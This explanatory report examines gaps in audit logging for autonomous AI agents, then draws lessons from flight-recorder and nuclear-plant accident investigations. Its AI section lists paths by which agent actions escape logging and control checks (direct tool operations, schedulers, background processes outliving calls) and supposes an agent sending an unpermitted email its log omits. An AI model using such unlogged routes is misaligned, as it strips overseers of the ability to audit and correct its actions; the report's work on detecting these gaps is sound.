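# Audit Logging Gaps and Unlogged Actions in Autonomous AI Agents

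## What an unlogged-action window is

The unlogged-action window, written W, is the time between an AI agent's action and the durable record of that action. A record is durable if it survives the failures it is meant to survive. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending emails, editing files or issuing refunds, and carries them out through software tools. The software around the model, called the agent harness, passes each request to a tool. In most systems the harness also writes the log that people later use to work out what the agent did. A log entry usually stays in temporary memory for milliseconds, seconds or minutes before it reaches safer storage, and a crash during that time destroys it.

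Engineers knew about this delay long before AI agents existed, because databases and flight recorders also buffer their data. But an agent may act many times a minute, and some of its actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can practically undo their effects.

### From a refund to a record

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives an invented example. An agent asks to refund a customer $450. A governance layer, which checks each request against the organisation's rules, approves the refund, and the agent pays it. Almost immediately, the database recording these events crashes and loses everything written in the previous few seconds. After the restart, the database looks normal, but an auditor trying to find out who authorised the refund finds no record.

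Between the agent's choice and the auditor's search lie eight stages, and people use the word "logged" for most of them.

| Stage | What happens to the refund | What "logged" means at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model picks the refund and a rule check allows it | Permission exists; the money may never move |
| Tool call | The harness sends the request to the payment tool | The agent asked |
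| Outside effect | The payment provider moves the money | The provider has an entry of its own |
| Capture | A logging component notices the call and composes an entry | One program holds the entry in memory |
| Buffer | The entry waits with others for a write | A crash can still erase it |
| Local disk | The operating system puts the entry on storage | It survives a power cut, but not an intruder who controls the machine |
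| Copy elsewhere | A second machine stores the entry | It survives the loss of the first machine |
| First reading | A person or a monitoring program looks at it | Somebody knows |

A log of decisions, like any intent record (an entry a system makes before it acts), does not show whether the action took place. Shaw crashed, froze and slowed parts of a decision service while it handled 155,946 requests. For 287 of them, the service recorded a decision that the client never received, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client set to refuse when in doubt would not have carried out any of those calls.

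The delay in the buffer depends on what the software waits for. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a logger that returns a signed receipt for each record, with a field showing whether the record is durable yet. On one test machine, receipts came back in a median of 0.14 milliseconds for buffered records, compared with 16 milliseconds when they waited for the disk.

Many programs do not wait for their data to reach the disk, and some of their developers may not realise it. According to the Linux manual's *write(2)* page, a successful write does not guarantee that the data is on disk, and the only way to be sure is to call fsync afterwards. In *Serious problem with ext4 with all kernels*, a user posting as Serious (2024) reported that a ten-megabyte file had still not reached the disk after 25 seconds, although the documentation seemed to promise five. The kernel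 developer Theodore Tso replied that this was not a bug. By default, Linux waits 30 seconds before it starts moving written data to storage, as Unix systems have done for decades.

So one entry can have several windows. If the logging program crashes but the operating system keeps running, data already handed to the operating system survives, and W is close to zero. In a power cut, the same entry may have a W of 30 seconds or more.

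When the threat is an intruder, the window lasts until a copy of the log entry is stored where the intruder can't reach it. *HARDLOG*, by Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, describes audit systems that collect entries in memory and send them to a safe place after tens of seconds, while an attacker needs only a few hundred milliseconds to erase the traces. These systems batch entries because a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands a second, and larger messages transfer data faster. In the paper's measurements, one-megabyte messages moved data up to 78 times faster than 512-byte ones.

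The last delay comes from administrators, who may fetch logs only once a day. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the time from a violation to its determination "audit detection latency" and treats it separately from whether an audit is possible.

### Four ways an action goes missing

When the refund has no trustworthy entry, the cause may be one of four failures, and they call for different repairs.

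The logging system may never have captured the action. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world, and worked out which of them each common type of control can check. Five paths get past every control that sits outside the operating system's kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool performs directly
- traffic through a local helper program
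- jobs handed to a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back into the harness

In tests of 15 actions against real products, the harness's own permission checks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect with no check and no decision record. The tests used only four of the 15 mapped paths, so the evidence for the other 11 comes from analysis alone.

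An unlogged-action window can also occur when the system captures an action but discards the entry because too many arrived at once. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) flooded auditing tools with events from a single process, and the widely used tool Sysdig dropped up to 90% of the events it should have kept. Tools built to keep every event instead slowed other applications, by as much as 59.1% on average.

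In Shaw's refund example, the record was lost from a buffer. To reproduce this kind of loss in a real database, Shaw set PostgreSQL to confirm writes before they reached the disk, then killed it under load in five runs. After the restarts, seven decisions that clients had already received were gone, at least one in every run. With the database's normal setting, five runs lost none.

Finally, someone may alter or delete the entry afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues cite a survey in which forensic analysts found signs of log tampering in 72% of their attack investigations.

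Buffer loss is the only gap caused entirely by delay. Reducing the window to zero would not record an action that no component saw, or save an entry that a full queue discarded. It would help only partly against tampering, because copying entries to another machine sooner leaves an intruder less to erase on the first machine but does not protect the copy.

Three terms keep these failures apart. **Coverage** is the share of relevant actions that the logging system captures at all. **Completeness** is the property that every relevant action has a record in the log. **Integrity** is the property that nobody has altered or removed the recorded entries. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 relevant actions, the system captures 950, and 940 entries reach durable storage. Coverage is 95%. The log is incomplete by 60 actions, 50 of which the system never saw and 10 of which it dropped or lost. Its integrity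 may still be perfect, since all 940 entries may stand exactly as written. (They may also be useless. Nian and colleagues give the case of a database call that appears in the log without its arguments or its result.)

Most of the engineering around agent logs goes into integrity. A common method is the hash chain, in which each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. But if the newest entries are deleted, the shorter chain still matches. Every chain in Shaw's five damaged databases passed verification. A hash chain also doesn't help with an action that was never logged, because, as Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, a line that was never written leaves no gap.

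Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an agent's log alone may not be enough to determine whether a claim about its actions is true. The proof uses two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission, which its log omits. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same answer for both, although the claim "every email had permission" is true only in the first. Signing the logs doesn't help, because the signatures cover the same entries. The proof assumes that the agent's side may leave actions out but never invents them, and that no other record would reveal the omission.

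Telling the two histories apart requires an independent record, written by a system that neither the agent nor its harness controls. In Zhao's worked case, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four. The mismatch doesn't show why the fourth email is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

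### How many actions a window exposes

If an agent performs λ actions a minute and its log has a fixed window of W minutes, a failure erases the records of the last W minutes, or λW actions on average. If the actions occur independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the chance that the window is empty is e^(−λW), so the chance that it contains at least one action is 1 − e^(−λW).

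If an agent takes 30 actions a minute and the window is 10 seconds, W is one sixth of a minute and λW is 5. A failure then loses five records on average, and the probability of losing at least one is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%. An agent that acts once a minute, with the same log, would lose at least one record in about 15% of failures.

These figures are per failure, so a yearly estimate also needs the failure rate. Shaw's damaged databases allow a rough estimate of the window from the number of records lost. Requests arrived at random, averaging 30 a second, and each crash destroyed 1.4 records on average, which implies an effective window of about 47 milliseconds. PostgreSQL's documentation allows for a window of a few hundred milliseconds.

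The simple formula needs care in three places. The first is buffer flushing, which many systems do on a timer. If the timer runs every 10 seconds, an entry waits up to 10 seconds. The agent above would lose an average of 2.5 records if a failure came at a random moment, and an average of 5 if it came just before a flush.

Agents also work in bursts. If the same agent performs all 30 of its actions at the start of each minute, the average exposure is still five, but five in six failures lose nothing and one in six loses all 30. Losses also cluster, because a relay that goes down loses a run of entries. Theodoro tested a statistical method for estimating how many actions a set of logs had missed. Its 95% intervals contained the true number 95% of the time when simulated losses affected single entries, but only 56% of the time when 12 consecutive actions were lost.

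λ has to count actions rather than tool calls, because one call can contain many actions. Theodoro gave one agent a tool that runs a whole script in a single call. The agent performed 86% of its 1,283 actions through that tool, and the logs held only one entry per script.

### Waiting for the record

Synchronous logging makes the action wait until its record is durable, which removes the window. Bounded-delay logging lets the action proceed at once and guarantees a durable record within a stated maximum time. No method can both let the action proceed at once and remove the window. Beshane argues that if the system answers before it has stored anything, a crash can always happen after it answers and before it stores the record.

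Logging is much slower when each record has to wait for the disk. Beshane's logger handled about 27,000 records a second with buffering and about 242 when each one waited. This hardly matters for a single agent, because 30 waits of 16 milliseconds take up only half a second of every minute. The slowdown becomes a problem when many agents share one log.

Ahmad and colleagues combined the two methods. Their system delays the rare events that tend to precede an attack, such as starting a program or changing permissions, until all log entries so far are safe on a separate device. Other events proceed immediately, and their entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. Programs ran 6.3% slower on average. With a 15-millisecond window, fewer than one in a hundred failures would happen while the 30-action agent had log entries that hadn't yet reached the device.

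Someone still has to check whether a stated bound is met. Shaw cites Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, in which a log operator promises to include each entry within a "maximum merge delay" and auditors find out afterwards whether it did so.

When logging stops working altogether, a system can fail closed, meaning it stops acting, or fail open, meaning it carries on. Shaw's client software can do either. In the open setting, it first writes a gap marker to the local disk, noting that a call ran without a recorded decision. When Shaw killed the database under this client, the fail-closed role had 199 of its 2,183 calls refused, while the fail-open role ran all 1,888 of its calls, 62 of them recorded only by a gap marker. Failing closed turns every logging fault into an outage of the agent, which may be why the product fails open by default.

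### Investigating and stopping

The tolerable delay depends on how the log is used. An investigator who reads the log a week later needs the entry to have survived, but whether it took 15 milliseconds or 30 seconds to become safe matters little if nothing failed in between. Ahmad and colleagues designed their system for this use and for routine health checks, not for real-time detection.

To stop the refund, somebody has to read the entry, judge it and intervene before the money can no longer be recovered. Every delay before the first reading counts against that deadline, as does the time needed to react. A synchronous record on a disk that nobody watches is excellent evidence, but it doesn't stop the refund. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings (2026)* points out that a bare action log can establish that an action ran, but not whether a person had the authority and the time to prevent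 it.

There are four kinds of evidence about these windows. Accident reports document how a missing record hindered a real investigation, but they cover only events that went wrong, so they can't show how often records are lost. A proof like Zhao's holds wherever its assumptions do, but it doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. Experiments measure losses under faults the experimenter chose. All of Shaw's ran on one laptop, and none involved a power cut. Written rules set out what operators must do, but operators may not follow them.

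Observing running systems reveals real delays and losses only where someone recorded them, and unrecorded actions are the hardest to count. Theodoro replayed agent sessions while killing and restarting the components that carried the logs, then estimated the number of missing actions from the overlap between the surviving records. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs when the estimate used a record of the affected systems' final state, and in 10 when it used the activity logs alone. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs.

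## What accident investigations found about flight recorders

Airliners and large helicopters carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound in memory built to survive a crash. Investigators have sometimes recovered a working recorder and found the last seconds or minutes of the flight missing. Their reports state when each recording ended, the probable reason, and how they reconstructed the rest, so they show in detail how a late or interrupted record hampers an investigation.

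### From the sensor to the protected memory

Sensors and onboard computers measure airspeed, altitude, control positions and other flight data. An acquisition unit combines the measurements into one stream and sends it to the flight data recorder, which stores it in crash-protected memory. A cockpit voice recorder, which may be combined with the flight data recorder, stores sound from the pilots' headsets and a cockpit microphone.

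A flight recorder samples each quantity at a fixed rate and misses whatever happens between samples. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) describes a helicopter that recorded vertical acceleration eight times a second, and sideways and lengthways acceleration four times a second. A jolt lasting a twentieth of a second could easily fall between two samples.

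Many operators also fit a quick access recorder, which writes a copy of the data to a removable card or disk. Staff collect the card or disk periodically and use the data to study how crews fly the aircraft. The recorder has no crash protection, but accident investigators often use its data. When Jarvis and Sleight wrote, no rule required manufacturers to keep the quick access recorder's buffer short.

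The main technical standard for protected recorders is ED-112A, from the European standards body EUROCAE. EUROCAE sells this standard and its successor, ED-112B, so the public cannot readily check whether either one limits how long data can take to get from the sensor to the protected memory.

A flight recorder has a low priority in an electrical emergency. It must draw on the most reliable power supply available, unless this would take power from equipment the aircraft needs in an emergency. *Installation and maintenance of recorders* (2019), a rule proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that recorders are essential to investigators but not critical for safe flight and landing.

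A voice recorder also has to stop at the right time, because once its memory is full, new sound overwrites the oldest. If it keeps running on the ground, it can erase the incident that investigators want to hear. This happened after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, the Boeing 737 that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in July 2026 with an alert advising crews and maintenance teams to cut the recorder's power after a reportable event. Longer recordings reduce the risk of erasure. European rules require 25 hours of sound on large aeroplanes that entered service from 2021, but only two hours on others.

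Some helicopters have a switch that automatically cuts power to the flight recorder after a violent jolt. In one accident, that switch probably stopped the recording too soon.

### The loss of G-REDL

On 1 April 2009, the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL was carrying passengers from a North Sea platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke apart. The rotor came off, the helicopter fell into the sea, and everyone on board died. The crew had almost no notice. At about 12:54:20 the co-pilot finished a routine radio message reporting that the helicopter was serviceable. Two and a half seconds later, a low oil pressure warning came on.

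The protected recorder captured four seconds of what followed and then stopped. It held 24 hours of flight data and an hour of sound, nearly all from before the failure. Jarvis and Sleight, who investigated for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, looked for the rest on the quick access recorder, but its recording had ended 34 seconds before the protected recorder's. The device kept up to two minutes of data in a buffer before writing them to its card. When the power failed, the unwritten data were lost, so the card contained nothing from after the first cockpit warning.

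Several other systems, none of them designed for accident investigation, had gone on recording.

| Source | What it held | Last entry |
|---|---|---|
| Quick access recorder | A copy of the flight data | 12:53:52 |
| Protected recorder | Flight data and cockpit sound | 12:54:26 |
| Radio recordings on the ground | The pilots' transmissions, including a mayday call | 12:54:42 |
| Gearbox and engine monitor | Warnings and status changes | 12:54:45 |
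| Radar recordings on the ground | Position and altitude | 12:54:47 |

The protected recorder missed about 20 of the 25 seconds between the first warning and the last radar reading. The other sources filled that gap only roughly. Radar gave an altitude every six seconds, and the radio recordings captured sound only while a pilot was transmitting. The cockpit displays had stored fault messages without the time of day, so investigators had to work out where they belonged in the sequence.

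Sound and data on the protected recorder ended together, which pointed to a loss of power. Other equipment on the same electrical supply kept working, so the remaining explanation was the jolt-sensing switch, which cuts the recorder's power when acceleration exceeds 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity. Manufacturers installed such switches to preserve the voice recording after a crash, under a rule that it must stop within 10 minutes. The last four seconds of data show no acceleration above 1 g, but a brief spike could have fallen between the samples. Jarvis and Sleight concluded that the switch had probably cut the power while the helicopter was still in the air.

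The branch had been reporting the problem since 1997. A newer version of the recorder standard, ED-112, already banned these switches as unreliable, but nobody had a programme to replace those in service. Jarvis and Sleight recommended the kind of sensor that triggers emergency radio beacons, which accounts for both the strength and duration of an acceleration.

The short recording was still useful. The manufacturer fed the four seconds of control movements into a simulation and found that the helicopter had stopped responding normally two seconds after the warning. The cockpit microphone had also picked up a change in the gearbox's vibration 3 minutes and 24 seconds before the warning. The change was too faint to hear, but investigators could see it when they separated the sound into frequencies.

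Investigators found the cause mainly by examining the wreckage. A fatigue crack had broken a gear, but they could not determine exactly where or why the crack began because about a third of the gear was never recovered. A longer recording would probably not have settled that question.

Some of the most suggestive data had reached durable storage a week before the accident, but nobody read them until after it. On 24 March the gearbox monitor recorded 667 warnings of metal particles in the oil. Its data card did not close properly that day, perhaps because it was full, and the software on the ground displayed no alert. Engineers did see more warnings the next day and found a metal particle, but they misidentified it.

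### A Boeing 777 and the 10-second advice

The year before, investigators had also lost data because of buffering. On 17 January 2008, the Boeing 777 G-YMMM was approaching London Heathrow from Beijing when its right engine lost power, and the left did the same seven seconds later. The aircraft touched down about 330 metres short of the runway's paved surface. Ice released inside the fuel system had restricted the fuel flow to both engines.

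In *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010* (2010), the Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the restriction in the right engine to a heat exchanger, where engine oil warms the fuel. Investigators thought the left engine had most likely been restricted in the same place, but the recorded data was too limited to completely rule out another location. Tests and a search of data from other flights suggested that another location was very unlikely, and investigators identified the probable cause despite the missing data.

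The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Air Accident Report* (2010) recommends that Boeing minimise the buffering of data before they reach the quick access recorder on every 777. Two further recommendations are for the European and American regulators to require protected recorders to store the position of the device that meters fuel to each engine. The report's summary does not state how many seconds of data were lost from the buffer.

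After G-REDL, Jarvis and Sleight asked the UK regulator for similar guidance covering all such equipment. The Civil Aviation Authority responded with *Minimising the use of Memory Buffers in Recording Hardware* (2013), a two-page safety notice. It refers to at least two British investigations that lost important data because of buffers of up to 120 seconds, and recommends that manufacturers and operators keep buffering to a minimum, "ideally to 10 seconds or less".

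This is advice, and it applies to quick access recorders, not to the protected ones. The authority chose the figure after considering the investigators' findings and asking the industry how much buffering its equipment used. The notice contains no calculation of how many seconds of data an investigation could do without.

The G-REDL times give a rough estimate of what a 10-second buffer would have saved. If the quick access recorder, which had its own electrical supply, kept power until the last radar reading at 12:54:47, it collected 55 seconds of data that never reached the card. With a 10-second buffer, it would have lost at most the last 10 seconds. The card's data would then have run until at least 12:54:37, which is 11 seconds after the protected recorder's data ended and late enough to cover more than half of the accident sequence. This estimate depends on the recorder having kept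 power that long, which the investigation did not establish.

### Backup power and EASA's nine cases

An airliner's engines drive its main generators, so recorders can lose power and stop when the engines do. A shorter buffer does not help a recorder without power. The remedy for voice recorders is a battery that takes over automatically and supplies about 10 minutes of power.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first recommended such batteries in the late 1990s, for both old and new aircraft. According to Claims Journal (2025), the FAA objected that refitting older aircraft would cost operators too much, and the board later accepted this. The final US rule, published in 2008, covered only new aircraft and gave manufacturers until April 2010 to comply.

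Flight data recorders are harder to back up because a recorder running on its own battery would have little to record if other equipment lost power. The acquisition unit typically needs 50 to 120 watts, more than the recorder itself uses, and the sensors, signal converters and network that connects them may need backup power too. EASA notes that existing backup supplies for recorders deliver at most 100 watts. The extra battery would weigh only about a kilogram, but manufacturers would also have to redesign the power supply to various other systems, and the arrangement differs between aircraft models. Some measurements would still be available without this work because they come from essential systems that already run on emergency power.

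EASA found nine accidents and serious incidents since 1996 in which large aeroplanes had lost flight data this way. The missing periods ranged from less than a minute to 19 minutes, the longest being on an Air Transat Airbus A330 in 2001. After two of the nine, involving an East Air A320 and an Alitalia A320, Russian and Italian investigators asked for backup power because the recorders had no electricity in the very last stage of the landing.

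EASA nevertheless proposed no new rule. It acknowledged that backup power would give investigators a better view of how an accident developed and how the crew handled it. But such cases were a small share of all accidents and incidents, and overall the gaps had not prevented investigators from finding the root causes. Voice recorders would also provide some information, since EASA had separately proposed backup power for them on new large aeroplanes. It judged that the remaining benefit did not justify the cost of a mandate.

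This reasoning has some weak points. EASA's table gives the aircraft, date and investigating authority for each case, but not the cause or how investigators established it, so a reader cannot check the central claim case by case. The list of nine cases is also incomplete, as the agency's wording, "at least", allows. It omits a Garuda Indonesia Boeing 737 that lost both engines in a thunderstorm over Java in 2002, after which both recorders failed, according to Claims Journal. Finally, a voice recorder can make up for missing flight data only if it has its own backup, and the rules did not cover thousands of older aircraft still flying.

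### Jeju Air 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 suffered a bird strike near Muan airport in South Korea. It landed on its belly, overshot the runway and hit a concrete embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, according to an NTSB analysis described in ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*. According to Quartz, the preliminary report placed the failure just before the pilots' mayday call but did not explain it.

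The aircraft had no backup for its voice recorder, according to media reports cited by The Korea Times (2025). It had entered service in 2009, shortly before the US requirement for a backup took effect. South Korea's rule, from January 2018, applied only to aircraft introduced after that date. A transport ministry official told lawmakers that more than half of the country's 101 Boeing 737-800s lacked a backup in January 2025. Worldwide, more than 1,800 passenger 737s built before 2010 were still in service, almost a quarter of the total.

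A 10-minute battery could have covered the four missing minutes of cockpit sound. In the Air Transat case, it would have covered about half of the 19 missing minutes. Another ministry official suggested that the pilots might not have switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that can generate electricity and would have kept both recorders running.

Authorities at first suspected that both engines had shut down and cut off the power, but a July 2025 update from the investigators complicates that explanation. According to AAP's *Jeju Air jet 'still had working engine' when it crashed*, the aircraft could have kept flying on its damaged engine after the pilots shut down the other. The Filipino Times reports that the crew shut down the left engine, the less damaged one, 19 seconds after the bird strike, and that the update does not explain why. If the right engine was still producing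 thrust and the recorders stopped because they lost power, investigators also have to explain the power loss.

The findings are disputed. The pilots' union called the update misleading because investigators had found bird remains in both engines. The Star's *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (2025) also cites a person at a briefing for the families, who said investigators had used recorder data to describe a disruptive surge in the left engine. The families thought the update seemed to blame the pilots without exploring other factors, and asked the investigators not to release it. The investigators withheld it, but news organisations obtained copies, according to NDTV.

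The investigation then fell behind. The Filipino Times gave June 2026 as the expected date of the final report, but Oman Observer's *A year on, Jeju Air crash report delayed* (2025) reported that the investigation board was about to miss its one-year deadline for even a progress report. In August 2026, police sought indictments of seven transport ministry officials, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). In November, the government announced a dedicated airport safety unit and a merger of scattered air traffic control functions, according to Edaily's *국토부, 공항안전 전담조직 신설…12·29 여객기 참사 후속조치* (2026). Neither action concerns the recorders' power supply.

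EASA's argument holds for part of this accident. The recorders apparently captured the bird strike and the engine shutdown, and a physical examination of both engines found no other defects. According to AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*, South Korean officials maintained that other sources could still establish the cause.

But the crew made most of the decisions that led to the belly landing during the missing four minutes. They did not lower the landing gear or extend the wing flaps, although both systems have power as long as one engine is running. Wreckage may show the position of a switch, but not what the pilots believed when they set it or left it alone. The gap makes it much harder to learn how the crew handled the emergency. EASA had recognised the benefit of being able to learn this, but judged it too small to justify a rule. Hassan Shahidi, head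 of the Flight Safety Foundation, told Claims Journal that if power loss had stopped the recorders, this was "cause for reevaluating the 2008 decision" not to refit older aircraft.

### Why the record fails with the aircraft

In these accidents, the events under investigation often caused the recording failure, whereas the estimate of λW lost records treats a failure as equally likely at any moment. When every engine stops, the recorders stop too unless another source of power takes over. On G-REDL, the break-up of the gearbox probably produced the jolt that tripped the switch. The gap was sometimes short compared with the hours of data that survived, but it covered the seconds investigators most needed.

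This is also why a low overall rate of missing recordings is only limited reassurance. EASA found few cases among all accidents and incidents, and a South Korean official called missing recorder data very rare. Neither statement gives the rate for accidents involving a total loss of engine power, which is what an investigator of such an accident needs to know.

Other sources filled part of the gap because the failure that disabled the flight recorders did not affect them. Radar and radio recordings of G-REDL were stored on the ground. At Muan, people on the ground had filmed the aircraft before it landed, and the footage suggested that one engine might have flamed out.

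Records kept in separate places can still share an error, however, if they rely on the same sensors. G-REDL's protected recorder and the ground radar both received altitude readings based on air-pressure probes on the helicopter's nose. When the helicopter left its normal attitude, the probes probably gave false readings. The recorder showed a climb of 14,500 feet a minute, which is beyond what the helicopter can do, and the radar altitude rose too. Investigators could recognise the error because a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface and does not use the probes, showed the helicopter descending.

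Accident reports don't cover flights where a recorder briefly lost power and the aircraft landed safely. Faults in the recording equipment can also go unnoticed. EASA reports that operators cannot automatically assess the quality of recorded data, and that the recommended inspection of recordings is annual. Investigators have found voice recorders on which the signals from different crew members cancelled each other out. In other cases they had the data but lacked correct instructions for converting them into measurements, which delayed the analysis by weeks or months.

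Judging a gap by whether investigators still found a cause can also understate its importance. If the surviving evidence points to one sufficient cause, investigators may be unable to tell whether the missing minutes contained another.

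## What accident investigations found about nuclear plant records

Much of a nuclear plant's log consists of alarms, which arrive only when a measurement crosses a limit or equipment changes state, whereas flight recorders sample at a fixed rate. Few alarms arrive on an ordinary day, but hundreds can arrive within minutes during an accident, and a logging system that normally keeps up falls behind.

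### The alarm printer at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was running at almost full power when the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

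The plant's computer printed alarms one line at a time. Hanover College's *Three Mile Island*, a set of teaching notes, gives the usually quoted figures of more than 100 alarms in two minutes and one printed line every four seconds.

At that speed the printer types 15 lines a minute. If 100 alarms arrive evenly over two minutes, the printer has typed 30 of them when the burst ends. The other 70 take another 4 minutes and 40 seconds, so the last alarm is printed that long after it sounded.

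More generally, if alarms arrive at *a* lines a minute and the printer types *p*, the backlog after *t* minutes is (*a* − *p*)*t* lines, and the newest alarm waits (*a* − *p*)*t*/*p* minutes. Here *a* is 50 and *p* is 15, so every minute of the burst adds 35 lines to the backlog and 2 minutes 20 seconds to the delay. The delay grows without limit as long as *a* exceeds *p*. An engineer who measured this printer on a quiet day would have found a delay of about four seconds, which would have been of little use for estimating the delay in an accident.

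The actual delay was far longer than 280 seconds. John Kemeny's presidential commission reported in 1979 that the printer ran more than two and a half hours behind events, and at one point jammed and lost information. At four seconds a line, two and a half hours is about 2,250 lines. Unless the jam caused much of the delay, alarms must have kept coming in faster than the printer could print them long after the first two minutes.

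The operators also had more than 750 alarm lights in the control room, according to *Three Mile Island*, the report of an inquiry for the US nuclear regulator (Rogovin and Frampton, 1980). But neither colour nor sound distinguished the critical alarms, and the panels didn't show which light had come on first. Some of the most useful information was missing. No instrument measured the flow of emergency water to the steam generators or the flow through the relief valve's discharge line, so a faster printer could not have reported either one. The operators took an unlit lamp to mean that the relief valve had closed.

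### Clocks that disagreed

Investigators had to reconstruct the accident from computer output, paper charts, handwritten logs and interviews. Many of the charts moved at only four to eight inches an hour. Rogovin and Frampton could place most time marks to within about three minutes, though they could match a sudden change on one chart to a change on another more precisely.

The times in the electronic records differed too. Two data systems recorded the same signal from the same instrument, but their times were 63 seconds apart at the start of the accident and 114 seconds apart about ten and a half hours later. One clock was therefore running faster than the other, so subtracting a constant would not line up the two records. The instruments' pressure readings also differed by roughly 50 pounds per square inch at two points in the day.

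An entry can have the wrong timestamp even if it reaches safe storage immediately, so this fault is separate from late recording. If two systems' clocks are a minute apart, an investigator comparing their records may put a cause after its effect.

Some questions would have remained even with better clocks. Rogovin and Frampton never established for certain why the valves in the water-purification system closed, the event that probably stopped the pumps. They relied on indirect evidence, such as how many hours enough water would take to leak into the compressed-air lines. They put their interpretations in square brackets to separate them from the recorded facts, and warned that in many cases it might never be possible to establish exactly what had happened.

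### Chernobyl's recording program

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. A Soviet commission's account of the accident, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later published in *INSAG-7*, describes several recording systems.

| Recorder | What it kept | Speed |
|---|---|---|
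| Paper charts | Slowly changing measurements | At most 240 mm of paper an hour |
| DREG, a program on the plant's central computer | Several hundred signals | About one second for direct measurements, one minute for some others |
| PRIZMA, another program on that computer | Calculated reactor conditions | Every five minutes, on printouts only |
| An oscilloscope installed for the test | Electrical behaviour of the turbine generator and some pumps | Fast enough to time events to a fraction of a second |

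DREG was the most useful of these, but it did not record the reactor's power or the flow of water through individual fuel channels, and it tracked only nine of the 211 control rods. It also had one of the lowest priorities on the computer, so other programs could delay it, and even a signal with a nominal one-second interval had an uncertain sampling time.

The program also stopped three times in the last hour, when the central computer restarted. The IAEA chronology puts the interruptions at 00:39:32 to 00:43:35, 00:52:35 to 00:59:54, and 01:12:10 to 01:18:49. They total 18 minutes, or 30% of the final hour. DREG took no samples while it was down, so no data from those periods could be recovered later. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the computer had detected the backlogged alarms but the printer had not yet typed them.

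DREG was running again for almost five minutes before an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. The Kurchatov Institute, the Soviet nuclear research centre, used the DREG data to test 13 proposed explanations, including sabotage, burst pipes and hydrogen explosions. The data contradicted all but one, a flaw in the control rods. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. As a rod moved down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there sped up.

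Times recorded to the whole second were therefore precise enough to rule out most causes, but they did not settle how quickly power surged. DREG recorded the alarms for high power and for a rapid rise in power at 01:23:43, three seconds after the button was pressed. *INSAG-7* states that no computer model reproduces so quick a surge. An article in Nuclear Engineering International disputes this, arguing that because of the rounding, the interval could have been almost four seconds, which one of the models does match. Two events stamped three seconds apart may be anywhere from just over two to just under four seconds apart, so the log is consistent with the longer interval but doesn't establish it. Another of the plant's records puts the button press a second earlier, at 01:23:39.

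Investigators had to use simulations to reconstruct what the recorders had missed. For a starting point, the last full set of reactor conditions on magnetic tape was from 01:22:30, 70 seconds before operators pressed the shutdown button. The turbine valves had closed in between, and the commission warned that conditions might have changed by the time the shutdown began.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011 flooded its backup generators and much of its electrical equipment. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power, and with it their control-room gauges and plant computers. Unit 3 kept some battery power until 13 March. Plant data stopped reaching the government's emergency system. The fixed radiation monitors around the site lost power, so staff measured radiation from vehicles.

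Workers carried car batteries into the control rooms, connected them to individual gauges and wrote down the readings. For much of the accident, the record consists of these scattered handwritten readings, and investigators have relied on computer models to reconstruct the hours between them. A 10-minute backup battery like the one in a cockpit voice recorder would have made little difference, because the control rooms had no normal power for more than a week.

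Unit 1's water-level gauge was wrong even after its power was restored. On the first evening, it showed water above the top of the fuel, but later analyses found that the fuel was already exposed by then. The gauge compares the reactor's water with a reference column, and the water in that column had probably boiled away.

### Rules for plant records

The US rules on records grew out of accidents and near misses. In February 1983, the automatic system at the Salem plant in New Jersey ordered a shutdown, but the circuit breakers that release the control rods stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand less than half a minute later. Investigators then reviewed a shutdown from three days before and found that the automatic system had failed then too. Nobody had noticed, because an operator had started a manual shutdown at almost the same moment. The computer had recorded the order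 of events, but the people who reviewed the first shutdown had not realized that it showed a failure.

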